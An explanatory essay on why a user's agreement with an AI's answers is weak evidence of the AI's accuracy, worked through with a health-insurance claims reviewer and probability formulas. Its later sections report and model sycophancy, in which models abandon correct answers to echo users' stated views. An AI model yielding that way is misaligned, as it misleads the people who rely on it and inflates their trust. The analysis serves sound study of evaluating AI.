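# Agreement with One's Own Judgment as Evidence That an AI Is Correct

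## Judging an AI without learning whether it was right

The simplest way to judge an adviser is to keep a record of how often the advice was right. This requires outcome feedback, which means learning afterwards whether a judgment or piece of advice was correct. People often get advice from AI systems without such feedback. But they usually have their own opinion to compare with the AI's answer, so they tend to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. An AI seems competent when it gives the answers its user expected and seems to make mistakes when it doesn't. This can be a reasonable way to judge an adviser, but it can also be nearly worthless, and the user has little way of telling which.

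Suppose a claims reviewer at a health insurer reads a hospital's claim and forms a view on whether the insurer should pay. Only then does her screen show whether an AI system that processed the same file would accept or reject the claim. She enters her final decision and opens the next claim. She never learns which of her decisions, or which of the AI's verdicts, were right.

The case is simplified, but there are real people in roughly her position, with a machine's verdict on the screen and the decision left to them. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of large American health insurers in which 44% reported using AI for claims adjudication, the step of deciding whether to pay. The brief adds that many insurers do not document how accurate their models are, so the reviewer may not even have a general accuracy figure.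 Some US states also require a person to make the decision when the answer is no. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the example of Illinois, where only a "clinical peer", and not an automated process alone, may refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary. Most of these laws concern medical necessity and may not cover clerical refusals, such as one for a missing form.

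### Why the outcome stays hidden

A wrong rejection would come to light mainly if the patient appealed, and patients hardly ever do. Insurers selling plans on the US federal marketplace denied about 85 million claims from in-network providers in 2024, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), and patients appealed at least 262,982 of them, or about 0.3%. Even an appeal gives unclear evidence of whether the denial was right, because the insurer itself hears it. Insurers upheld their original decision 66% of the time, and only a few thousand cases went on to an independent reviewer. Almost none of the other denials were looked at again, so these figures don't show whether they were right. Wrongly accepted claims are probably even harder to notice, since a hospital that has been paid has little reason to complain. An auditor might catch some, but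 the reviewer in this example never finds out.

In some other fields, the answer arrives too late to learn from. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, mention college admissions, long-term investment and matchmaking. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, add diet and career advice, and point out that an outcome may have many causes even when it does arrive. Someone who rewrites a job application on an AI's advice and gets no interview has learned very little about whether the advice was good.

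In other cases the decision itself prevents anyone from learning whether it was right. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial never finds out whether he would have turned up in court, which is the main example in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). This is called selective labels, meaning that the decision-maker sees outcomes only for the people she let through. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists loans, school and job admissions, and healthcare among the places where it happens. The feedback that does come in is one-sided. A lender learns about the bad loans she made but not about the good borrowers she turned away. In a toy model from the same paper, every accepted case turns out well, so a program refitted on those cases alone scores better the further it goes in the direction it had already taken.

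Some questions have no settled answer. Jones and colleagues name historical, interpersonal and political matters. *General method*, the methods chapter of an Oxford thesis on advice-taking, gives everyday examples, such as where to go on holiday or whether to do a postgraduate degree. It isn't clear what would count as outcome feedback on such questions.

Another reason, as Jones and colleagues note, is that people mostly consult AI systems about things they don't already know, which leaves them badly placed to spot an error. The claims reviewer is better placed than most, because she has training and a view of her own.

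### The standard advice experiment

Psychologists studied advice long before chatbots existed, and their usual set-up, the Judge-Advisor System, closely fits the reviewer's situation. The "judge" is the person who has to decide, and the adviser can be a human or a machine. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which uses the design with several AI advisers at once, describes three stages.

1. The participant sees a question and gives an answer. This is the initial judgment, the answer a person holds before seeing the AI's answer. Often the participant also states how confident she is.
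2. The AI's answer appears.
3. The participant gives a final judgment, which may be the same as the initial one or different.

In some versions, participants learn the correct answer in a fourth step. In others, they go straight to the next question. Running the same experiment both ways shows the effect of feedback. Jones and colleagues did this with reasoning questions and an AI that argued for an answer in a text conversation of up to five minutes.

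The tasks vary a lot. Lu and Yin gave people 22 facts about two strangers at a real speed-dating event and asked whether one of them wanted to see the other again. The screen then showed a model's prediction and whether it matched the participant's. In one task in *General method*, people place a historical event on a timeline of the twentieth century, then see an adviser's marker slide into position. If feedback is on, a gold star marks the true year.

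If a reviewer's final decision matches the AI's, she may have changed her mind or she may have already agreed. Recording her judgment before she sees the AI's advice makes it possible to tell which happened. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people's use of AI advice and found that 20 recorded an initial judgment first, while four showed the advice together with the question (some did both). If the insurer's software put the AI's verdict at the top of the file, the reviewer would have no independent first opinion to compare it with, and her agreement would be even weaker evidence that the AI was right.

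Unlike anyone at work, the experimenter also knows the right answers, so she can fix how accurate the AI is and separately vary how often it agrees with people. Lu and Yin set their models' predictions by hand for this purpose. In an insurance office, accuracy and agreement can't be varied separately, and the reviewer sees only the agreement.

*General method* acknowledges three limitations of the design: the experiment compresses a long relationship with an adviser into one short session, the advice usually comes without reasons or discussion, and every question has an objectively correct answer. Participants who get no feedback are therefore missing an answer that exists, but when someone asks an AI about a quarrel with her sister, there may be no such answer.

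### Measuring how far advice moves people

When answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists working with an AI, trace back to Harvey and Fischer (1997):

weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) / (advice − initial judgment)

Suppose the reviewer has to estimate a fair payment for a procedure. Her estimate is $1,000, the AI's is $1,400, and she settles on $1,100. She has moved $100 of the $400 between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 100/400 = 0.25. A value of 0 means she kept her own estimate, and 1 means she adopted the AI's. The value would be −0.25 if she had moved away from the AI's estimate to $900, and 1.25 if she had overshot it to $1,500. Researchers commonly set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, although Rosbach and colleagues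 warn that this can hide how strongly some people react.

If the AI's figure is also $1,000, the weight of advice formula divides by zero. *General method* describes the usual practice as discarding those trials, so the measure covers only disagreement. If a reviewer becomes twice as sure of her figure after seeing the AI give the same one, the measure doesn't record the change. For yes-or-no tasks, the thesis instead measures how far the person's stated confidence shifts in the direction of the advice, so growing surer after agreement and less sure after disagreement both count as influence.

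For yes-or-no decisions, Lu and Yin also use a simpler measure, the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person ends up adopting the AI's answer. Suppose the reviewer handles 50 claims and her initial judgment matches the AI's verdict on 38 of them, an agreement rate of 38/50, or 76%. If she adopts the AI's verdict on 3 of the remaining 12, her switch fraction is 3/12, or 25%.

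Another measure, how often her *final* decision matches the AI's, overstates its influence on her. If she sticks to her view wherever the two agreed, her final decisions match the AI's in 41 of 50 cases, or 82%, but 38 of those 41 matches were there before she saw the AI's answers. Lu and Yin report both measures, and they warn readers not to confuse final agreement, which partly reflects reliance, with the agreement between the model and people's first answers.

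### Trust and reliance

The switch fraction measures reliance, which is acting on the AI's advice. The research literature distinguishes this from trust, the attitude that the AI is competent. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and infer reliance from behaviour. Lu and Yin, for example, had participants rate their overall trust in the model from 1 to 7.

Trusting an AI and using it can each occur without the other. A student interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI "terrible at math" but still used it when stuck at two in the morning, because nobody else was awake. The claims reviewer might also rely on an AI she distrusts if she had a daily quota and no time to dispute its answers.

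Raees and Papangelis remark that a person may put high trust in a system that aligns with them without having properly assessed its advice. Suppose an AI's verdict matches a reviewer's on every claim for a month. Her trust may rise throughout, though she has never had occasion to follow the AI's advice against her own judgment. Her switch fraction is undefined because there are no disagreements to divide by. No one will learn whether her trust would turn into reliance until the AI first contradicts her.

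People can rely heavily on an AI without relying on it wisely. Raees and Papangelis use a stricter notion, appropriate reliance, which is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Their review excluded studies that measured only agreement or switching, because people can switch from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. Telling these apart requires the correct answers, which the experimenter has but the person reviewing the AI's advice does not.

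### Three conclusions people draw

The reviewer does have a running record of matches and mismatches between the AI's answers and her own judgment. She can draw three different conclusions from it, which are worth separating because the evidence may be good for one and poor for another.

Suppose a reviewer and an AI both reject an insurance claim for a knee scan, and she concludes that this particular decision was right. On a yes-or-no question, two matching answers are either both right or both wrong, so she needs some reason to think they are more likely to be right. She can calculate how much more likely with fairly simple probability if she knows how often she and the AI are each right and whether their mistakes have common causes.

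After some weeks, the reviewer notices that the AI nearly always agrees with her and concludes that it is good at its job. She will then apply that conclusion to claims she finds hard, where she has no firm view of her own to check the AI's verdict against, and where it may do the most good or the most damage. But a high agreement rate can come from many things besides skill. According to KFF, insurers on the federal marketplace denied 19% of in-network claims in 2024, so a program that accepted every claim without reading it would have matched the final decision on the other 81%.

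An AI can also agree with a user because it has learned sycophancy, the tendency to match or praise the user's stated view even when this makes it less accurate. A claims system would be sycophantic if it tended to repeat the draft decision the reviewer had entered, even on files where it would otherwise have returned a different and correct one.

When an AI rejects a claim that a reviewer would have paid, she may conclude that the AI has made a mistake. If the question has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. She needs some further evidence, such as a page in the file that the system misread. Often she will have only her feeling of certainty, and people tend to give their own views more weight than their accuracy warrants. If she settles every such disagreement in her own favour, she will never discover her own mistakes this way.

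## What agreement proves when the two judgments are independent

If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she can learn something about the AI's accuracy, b, by counting how often they agree. How much she learns depends on her own accuracy, a, the share of claims she would decide correctly alone.

Suppose she is right on 70% of claims and the AI on 80%. Their answers can match in two ways. On 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of claims both are right. On 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% both are wrong. The agreement rate, g, is therefore 62%. In general:

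g = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Multiplying the two chances is valid only if the judgments are independent. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses this formula to calculate how often a person and an image-recognition program would both be right or both be wrong on the same picture by chance alone.

When a person and an AI judge independently, only the truth influences both their answers. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, explain that this shared truth brings answers together, while errors the two don't share drive them apart. A more accurate AI's answers depend more on the truth, so they agree with the person's more often.

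### Why the raw agreement rate misleads

An AI that is right 60% of the time would agree with the same reviewer on 0.42 + 0.12 = 54% of claims. If she treated the agreement rate as a measure of accuracy, she would think the 80% AI was right 62% of the time and the 60% AI was right 54% of the time, so the 20-point difference between them would shrink to 8. These accuracy rates match those in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020), which gave people computer-generated advisers that were right 80% or 60% of the time on a task of judging which of two boxes held more dots, and adjusted the difficulty to keep each participant right about 70% of the time.

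The formula can be rearranged to show where the shrinking comes from:

g − 0.5 = (2a − 1)(b − 0.5)

The agreement rate's distance from 50% equals the distance of the AI's accuracy from 50%, multiplied by 2a − 1, where a is the reviewer's accuracy. For a reviewer who is right 70% of the time, the multiplier is 0.4, so an AI that is right 80% of the time, 30 points above chance, agrees with her 62% of the time, only 12 points above chance. The table gives agreement rates for reviewers of different ability.

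| Reviewer's accuracy | Agreement with a 60% AI | Agreement with an 80% AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| 90% | 58% | 74% | 16 points |
| 70% | 54% | 62% | 8 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | none |
| 40% | 48% | 44% | −4 points |

A reviewer's rate of agreement with an AI equals the AI's accuracy only if she never errs. If she is very good, the two are close. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a paper on image recognition, calculates that two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time agree 90.5% of the time. A reviewer who is right half the time will agree with every AI half the time, however accurate it is. If she is right less than half the time, she will agree more often with the less accurate AI.

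Pescetelli and Yeung saw a milder version of this in a computer simulation of agents who judged one another without outcome feedback. Agents who were poor at the task gave a narrower range of trust ratings because they had trouble telling good advisers from bad ones. Pescetelli and Yeung also write that someone relying on agreement will always underestimate an adviser unless she is perfect herself, but this is true only of advisers who do better than chance. An AI that was right on 40% of claims would agree with the 70% reviewer on 46% of them, so she would slightly overestimate its accuracy.

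### Working back from agreement to accuracy

If the reviewer knows her own accuracy, she can undo the shrinking by solving the formula for b:

b = (g − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

An AI that was always wrong would still agree with her whenever she was wrong, on 1 − a of the claims, so she subtracts 1 − a from the agreement rate. She then divides by 2a − 1, the difference between the agreement rates of an AI that is always right and one that is always wrong. With 62% agreement, she estimates the AI's accuracy as (0.62 − 0.3)/0.4 = 80%, and with 54% agreement, she gets 60%.

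The division also magnifies chance error. Over 50 claims, an agreement rate that should be 62% can easily come out 14 points higher or lower by chance (two standard errors). Dividing by 0.4 turns that into about 34 points either way on the AI's accuracy, which is too wide to be much use. To separate the 80% AI from the 60% one by two standard errors, she would need roughly 300 claims with each, compared with about 40 if she had outcome feedback. If her own accuracy were 55%, the divisor would be 0.1, and any chance error would be multiplied by ten.

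There is also a limit on how high independent agreement can go. Subtracting g from a gives

a − g = (1 − b)(2a − 1)

Neither bracket is negative when a is at least 0.5, so g cannot exceed a. A perfect AI matches the reviewer exactly when she is right, which is 70% of the time. An AI that makes mistakes will make more of them on the claims she got right, because there are more of those, so it loses more matches than it gains.

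The reviewer's agreement rate in the earlier example was 76% over 50 claims. If she is right 70% of the time, the inverse formula puts the AI's accuracy at 115%, which is impossible. With only 50 claims this could be luck, since 76% is less than one standard error above the 70% ceiling. With 380 matches out of 500, the same rate would be nearly three standard errors above it, and luck would be a poor explanation. Either she is better at the job than she thinks, or the AI's mistakes are correlated with hers, perhaps because it copies her. An agreement rate above her own accuracy should make her suspicious, although many people would trust the AI more because of it.

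### What agreement says about a single claim

The reviewer, who is right 70% of the time, and the AI, which is right 80% of the time, agree on 62% of claims and are both right on 56%. So when they agree, they are right 56/62 of the time, or about 90%. Before seeing the AI's answer, the reviewer should have been 70% sure of her own, so agreement cuts her chance of error from 30% to about 10%.

They disagree on the other 38%. She is right and the AI wrong on 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of claims, and the AI is right and she is wrong on 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. So when they disagree, her answer is right only 14/38 of the time, or about 37%, and she should switch to the AI's. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei note in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* that there is an optimal way to weight independent reviewers if their accuracies are known. With two reviewers, a yes-or-no question and no other evidence, this means following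 the more accurate one. If she always did this, she would end up agreeing with the AI every time and would be right 80% of the time instead of 70%.

The 90% and 37% are averages over all claims, and they apply to an individual claim only if paying and refusing are equally likely to be correct beforehand. If 80% of claims deserve payment, and each party is as accurate on good claims as on bad ones, then the two are right about 97% of the time when both accept. When both reject, as with the knee scan, they are right only 70% of the time, because good claims are so common that a fair number of double rejections are good claims that both got wrong. When they disagree, payment is more likely to be correct whichever of them proposed it, even if the AI wanted to refuse.

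If the AI is only guessing (b = 0.5), a match gives the reviewer no additional evidence that she is right. The two agree on half the claims and are both right on 35% of all claims, so she is right in 70% of the matches, the same as her accuracy without the AI.

### When there are many ways to be wrong

Now suppose the reviewer has to choose one of five billing codes for a procedure. Two people who are both wrong need no longer give the same answer, so a match is harder to get by mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extend the formula to this case in order to measure how alike two language models are. If each party's wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options, then with k options

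g = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1)

The reviewer and the AI are both wrong on 6% of procedures. With five codes, they choose the same wrong one on 6%/4 = 1.5% of procedures. They agree on 57.5% and are both right on 56%, so the code they agree on is right about 97% of the time. With 100 codes, it would be right about 99.9% of the time.

The agreement rate also becomes a better guide to the AI's quality. The AI that is 80% accurate now agrees with the reviewer on 57.5% of procedures, and the one that is 60% accurate agrees on 45%. That is a difference of 12.5 points, compared with 8 in the yes-or-no version.

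The philosopher C. I. Lewis illustrated this idea in 1946 with unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. A false witness could tell any of a very large number of stories, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if several told the same false one. Lewis compared this to drawing the one white marble from a very large number of marbles several times in a row.

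Lewis thought that each report still needed some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour denied this in 1985, arguing that enough agreement among independent witnesses would establish the truth even if no single report supported it on its own. The encyclopedia sketches a proof by Erik Olsson that Lewis was right, at least under the usual definitions in probability theory. (Michael Huemer, who had earlier given a similar argument, now objects to those definitions.) The billing codes show why. An AI that picks one of five codes at random is right 20% of the time, and it has the same 20% chance of matching the reviewer whether she is right or wrong. When they match, she is therefore still right 70% of the time.

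McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, argues that a claim's low prior probability doesn't by itself lower a witness's credibility when the improbability comes only from how specific the claim is, as when someone reports the winning number in a fair lottery. By that argument, an AI that puts the fair payment at $1,437.20 isn't less credible just because that exact figure was very unlikely in advance. If the reviewer has independently written down $1,437.20 as well, the match is very strong evidence that the AI is correct.

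This result depends heavily on the assumption that wrong answers spread evenly. Multiple-choice questions often have one tempting wrong option. If both parties chose it every time they erred, five codes would be no better than two, and agreement would again be right 90% of the time.

### What overconfidence does

All of this requires the reviewer to know her own accuracy, and she may well have it wrong. Suppose she is right on 70% of claims but believes she is right on 90%, and the AI judges independently and is right on 95%. They will agree on 0.665 + 0.015 = 68% of claims. If she puts 68% and her believed accuracy of 90% into the inverse formula, she will estimate the AI's accuracy as (0.68 − 0.1)/0.8 = 72.5%.

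So she concludes that an excellent AI is mediocre and clearly worse than she is. Her arithmetic is correct, but she has counted many of her own mistakes as the AI's.

The effect on individual disagreements is worse. She believes she is right 90% of the time and the AI 72.5%, so she will think her own answer is correct in about 77% of their disagreements, when it is actually correct in about 11%. Collecting more claims won't help, since the agreement rate will settle at 68% and her estimate of the AI's accuracy at 72.5%. She would estimate even a perfect AI's accuracy at only 75%, below the 90% she assumes for herself, so no independent AI could persuade her to defer to it.

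Treating the raw agreement rate as the AI's accuracy is the extreme form of the same error. It amounts to assuming that one is never wrong, because the inverse formula gives b = g when a = 1.

Underconfidence raises the estimate instead. If the same reviewer believed she was right only 60% of the time, she would estimate the accuracy of an 80%-accurate AI at 110%. That impossible result gives her a reason to check her assumptions, whereas the 72.5% she gets when overconfident looks plausible.

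### The three conditions

Agreement measures an AI's accuracy only if the user is better than chance, she knows how much better, and the two judgments are independent.

For agreement to be evidence that the AI is correct, the reviewer must do better than chance. On a yes-or-no question, that means being right more than half the time. With five equally tempting options, the threshold is 20%, so a reviewer who picks the right billing code 40% of the time can still tell a good AI from a bad one. She will agree with an AI that is right 80% of the time on 35% of procedures, and with one that is right 60% of the time on 30%. *Psychology of advisor choice*, a chapter of Jaquiery's thesis, includes the same qualification.

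A good overall average doesn't guarantee that a reviewer is usually right on every type of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that people who are usually right across a broad range of questions are probably wrong more often than not on some narrow, confusing ones, such as cases that depend on a witness who seems honest but is lying. A reviewer who is right on 70% of all claims might be right on only 40% of those where the hospital's notes are misleading. On those claims, the AI that agrees with her more often is the less accurate one, and she couldn't tell this from her tally.

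Knowing one's own accuracy is hard without outcome feedback, but a modest amount of checking helps a lot. eBay's *A Surprising Pitfall of Human Judgement and How to Correct It* recommends that companies testing software against human judgments have experts re-judge a subset of the cases, learn from this how often the ordinary judges err, and correct the agreement figure accordingly. An insurer could have senior staff re-examine 200 of the reviewer's decisions and use the result as her accuracy, a, for thousands of others.

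A third judge makes it possible to estimate accuracy without experts. The reviewer's edge over chance is 2a − 1 and the AI's is 2b − 1, and by the agreement formula, 2g − 1 is the product of the two edges. Suppose the reviewer matches one AI on 62% of claims and another on 54%, and the two AIs match each other on 56%. The three products are then 0.24, 0.08 and 0.12. Multiplying the two that involve the reviewer and dividing by the third gives the square of her edge, 0.24 × 0.08 / 0.12 = 0.16, so her edge is 0.4 and her accuracy is 70%.

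*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) treats the more general problem, with at least three judges who may be better at recognising one answer than the other. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) does something similar for multiple-choice exams, with the example of a shipowner who knows nothing about sailing and has to grade sailors. An edge of −0.4 has the same square as an edge of 0.4, so the reviewer still has to assume that she is better than chance. All three judges must also be independent of one another. This is a strong assumption for two AI systems, since Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

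Two judgments can be dependent even if neither party sees the other's answer. *Jury Theorems* gives the example of a secret ballot, where no vote affects another but the votes are correlated because the voters have heard the same witnesses. The reviewer and the AI read the same file, so a misleading page can mislead both.

The formula can fail even for two judges who have no such page in common, if both are worse on the same kind of claim. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) stresses that agreement depends on how common each true answer is and on how accurate each judge is for each answer. Suppose 80% of claims deserve payment, and the reviewer is right on 90% of those but on only half of the rest, so she is right on 82% overall. The program that accepts every claim unread will agree with her whenever she accepts, which is also 82% of the time. The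 inverse formula then rates the program at 100%, though its true accuracy is 80%. She could detect this program by noticing that it never refuses a claim, but one that only leaned towards acceptance would be harder to detect.

In *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement*, Uebersax (1989) describes methods for inferring the accuracy of yes-or-no ratings from agreement between raters, but cautions that the result may be only an upper bound on accuracy, depending on how the raters work.

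*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) contains an identity that shows how much rests on this condition. For yes-or-no questions, and with no assumption of independence, it comes to

b = g + (1 − a) − 2w

where w is the share of questions on which both parties are wrong. The reviewer can count g, and she may have a fair idea of a, but without outcome feedback she can't see w. If the judgments are independent, w is 6% and the AI's accuracy is 80%. If they aren't, w could be anything from 0 to 30%, and the same 62% agreement rate fits an AI that is right on 92% of claims and one that is right on 32%.

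## When agreement is not independent: shared errors, leading questions and sycophancy

The agreement formula fails when something other than the truth makes the user and the AI more likely to give the same answer. Jaquiery and Yeung mention two ways this can happen with any adviser. The adviser and the person may share biases, or the adviser may fit the advice to what the person already believes. With AI systems there are at least four ways. The user and the model may have learned the same mistake from the same texts, the user's question may give away the answer she expects, her "own" view may have come from an AI, or the model may drop its answer and adopt hers. All four raise the share of questions on which both are wrong, which she can't observe.

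### The same mistake from the same texts

Suppose the rule for paying for a second knee scan changed last year, and most web pages still describe the old rule. The reviewer learned the old rule from one of those pages, and the AI's developer trained the model on thousands of them. Whenever a claim depends on this rule, the reviewer and the AI give the same wrong answer, though neither has seen the other's.

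Suppose this happens on 10% of claims, she and the AI judge the rest independently, and their overall accuracies are still 70% and 80%. They now agree on about 74% of claims instead of 62%, but the answer they agree on is right only 84% of the time, down from 90%.

Some evidence suggests that models pick up mistakes people already make. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared three language models with the human forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, across five topics. On questions settled before ChatGPT's launch, the forecasters guessed too high or too low on much the same topics as the models (a correlation of 0.87). These forecasters couldn't have got their errors from ChatGPT, so Spiro suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training data.

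This is weak evidence, because the correlation rests on only five data points, one per topic, and it turned slightly negative on the 60 questions settled later. People and models were also forecasting the same events. If new technologies arrived more slowly than anyone had reason to expect, both would look too optimistic about technology even if neither had influenced the other.

### Asking a second AI

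A reviewer worried about shared mistakes might ask another company's model. This helps only if the second model makes different mistakes, and several studies have measured how much models' mistakes overlap.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models both answered wrongly. On a test with four options per question, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another test, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, which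 matches what Goel and colleagues found.

Kim and colleagues also had one model mark other models' answers by comparing them with its own. It overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and it underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own were wrong. A person who judges an AI's competence by whether it agrees with them is using the same method.

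Some of the overlap comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option attracts every model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to subtract this. They gave 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, ten sets of test questions. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong options attract models in general. On average, pairs still shared wrong answers more often than this predicted. (The user should worry about the overlap they subtracted too. An error that both models make because an option is tempting is still an error.)

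They then looked for signs that two models would err more independently. How much the models' answers to open-ended questions differed in meaning did not predict this. On a scale where 0 is the error overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs closest in meaning scored 0.141 and the pairs furthest apart scored 0.139. A better predictor was a measure that uses a file-compression program to estimate how much structure two models' texts share. Error overlap fell from 0.167 for the pairs most similar on this measure to 0.086 for the least similar, which is still more than chance. So two chatbots that give a user quite different opinions may still make the same factual mistakes.

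Asking many models doesn't necessarily fix this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but someone without the answer key couldn't tell which one.

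Spiro found the same in forecasting. Across 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because error here is the stated probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so two excellent forecasters who both gave an event a 30% chance would have identical errors.

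### Questions that give away the answer

A user can create agreement by the way she asks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot whether movies are getting longer, or whether it's just her. The chatbot will probably tell her she is right, and it will probably also agree with someone who asks whether they are getting shorter.

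This can happen without any flattery. If the reviewer asks for reasons to refuse the claim for the knee scan, an honest answer will list reasons to refuse it. Batista and Griffiths cite work by Leung and Urminsky on a similar habit in web searches. People search for something like "caffeine health risks", get pages about risks, and don't notice that their search terms narrowed the results.

Batista and Griffiths treat this as a sampling problem. If a source reports facts about the world regardless of what the user thinks, enough facts will correct a wrong hunch. If it instead selects examples that fit her hunch, she will get fitting examples whether the hunch is right or wrong. Each one makes her more confident if she takes it for an ordinary fact. Even a perfectly logical reasoner would make this mistake if she assumed the source was unbiased. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over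 many such reasoners, the source does not change the mix of right and wrong hunches, even as each person grows more confident in hers.

One experiment showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, then got a new sequence from an AI. When the sequences came from a list of random even numbers fixed in advance, 29.5% found the rule. When GPT-5.1 chose the sequences with no special instructions, only 5.9% did, and their confidence rose about as much as that of people whose AI was instructed to be sycophantic. The fixed list had the advantage that it couldn't depend on the participant's guess.

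### Views that came from an earlier AI answer

Suppose that a month ago the reviewer read the old rule about second scans in an AI-written summary above some search results. She remembers the rule but not where she read it. She rejects a claim, and the insurer's AI rejects it too. If the same model produced both the summary and the verdict, their agreement is not independent evidence that the verdict is correct.

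Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, studied the same problem in people. Students guessed the years of 100 historical events, and each saw the guesses of an earlier student, who served as the adviser. Some guessed before seeing the adviser's guess, and others after. In one experiment, the researchers asked those who saw it first to write down what they would have guessed without it. They couldn't do this very well, and their answers were typically 20 years from the adviser's, compared with 55 years for students who had guessed first.

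They then trusted the adviser more. In another of the experiments, Koehler and Beauregard asked how likely it was that the true year fell within a range around the adviser's guess. Students who had seen the guess first said 53% on average, and those who had guessed first said 48%, though by then both groups had the same information. The true year fell in the range only 18.5% of the time. The difference between the groups was small, and we can't tell from this experiment how large it would be with AI advice, since people may trust an AI's answer more than a random student's.

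Lorenz (2011) found that when people in a group learned one another's estimates, their opinions moved closer together and they grew more confident, without becoming more accurate.

### Models that yield to the user's view

Sycophancy is the most direct source of dependence, because the model's answer changes when the user states hers. The main reason seems to be that developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people like agreement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini, with no special instructions, agreed with users' stated views on contested questions 71.7% of the time. The rate fell to 54.8% when the model was told to put accuracy before agreement. These questions are matters of opinion, so agreeing isn't a mistake, and it's hard to say what the right rate would be. But a 17-point change from an instruction alone suggests that much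 of the agreement didn't depend on the merits of the users' views.

They also tested factual questions, where a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer. The model was right 59.6% of the time without special instructions and 81.9% of the time when told to be objective. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, in which a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

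### What copying does to the evidence

Suppose an AI simply repeats the reviewer's view on half of her claims, so that its copying rate, s, is 0.5. On the other half it judges independently and is right 80% of the time. She is right 70% of the time. They always agree on the copied half, and on the other half they agree 62% of the time, as before:

agreement rate = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.62 = 81%

On the copied half, the AI is only as accurate as she is:

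AI's accuracy = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 75%

If she knew that she was right 70% of the time, she would see that 81% agreement is too high for an independent AI. But if she believes she is right 90% of the time, 81% looks ordinary, and the inverse formula gives the AI an accuracy of (0.81 − 0.1)/0.8, or about 89%. If the AI had never copied her, she would have estimated 65%. Copying made the AI 5 points less accurate but raised her estimate by 24 points. She would even rate it above the independent AI in the last section, which was right on 95% of claims and which she put at 72.5%.

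| Copying rate | AI's accuracy | Agreement rate | Her estimate of the AI's accuracy | Chance she is right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 62% | 65% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 77.5% | 71.5% | 77% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 81% | 89% | 78% |
| 0.75 | 72.5% | 90.5% | over 100% | 73% |
| 1 | 70% | 100% | over 100% | 70% |

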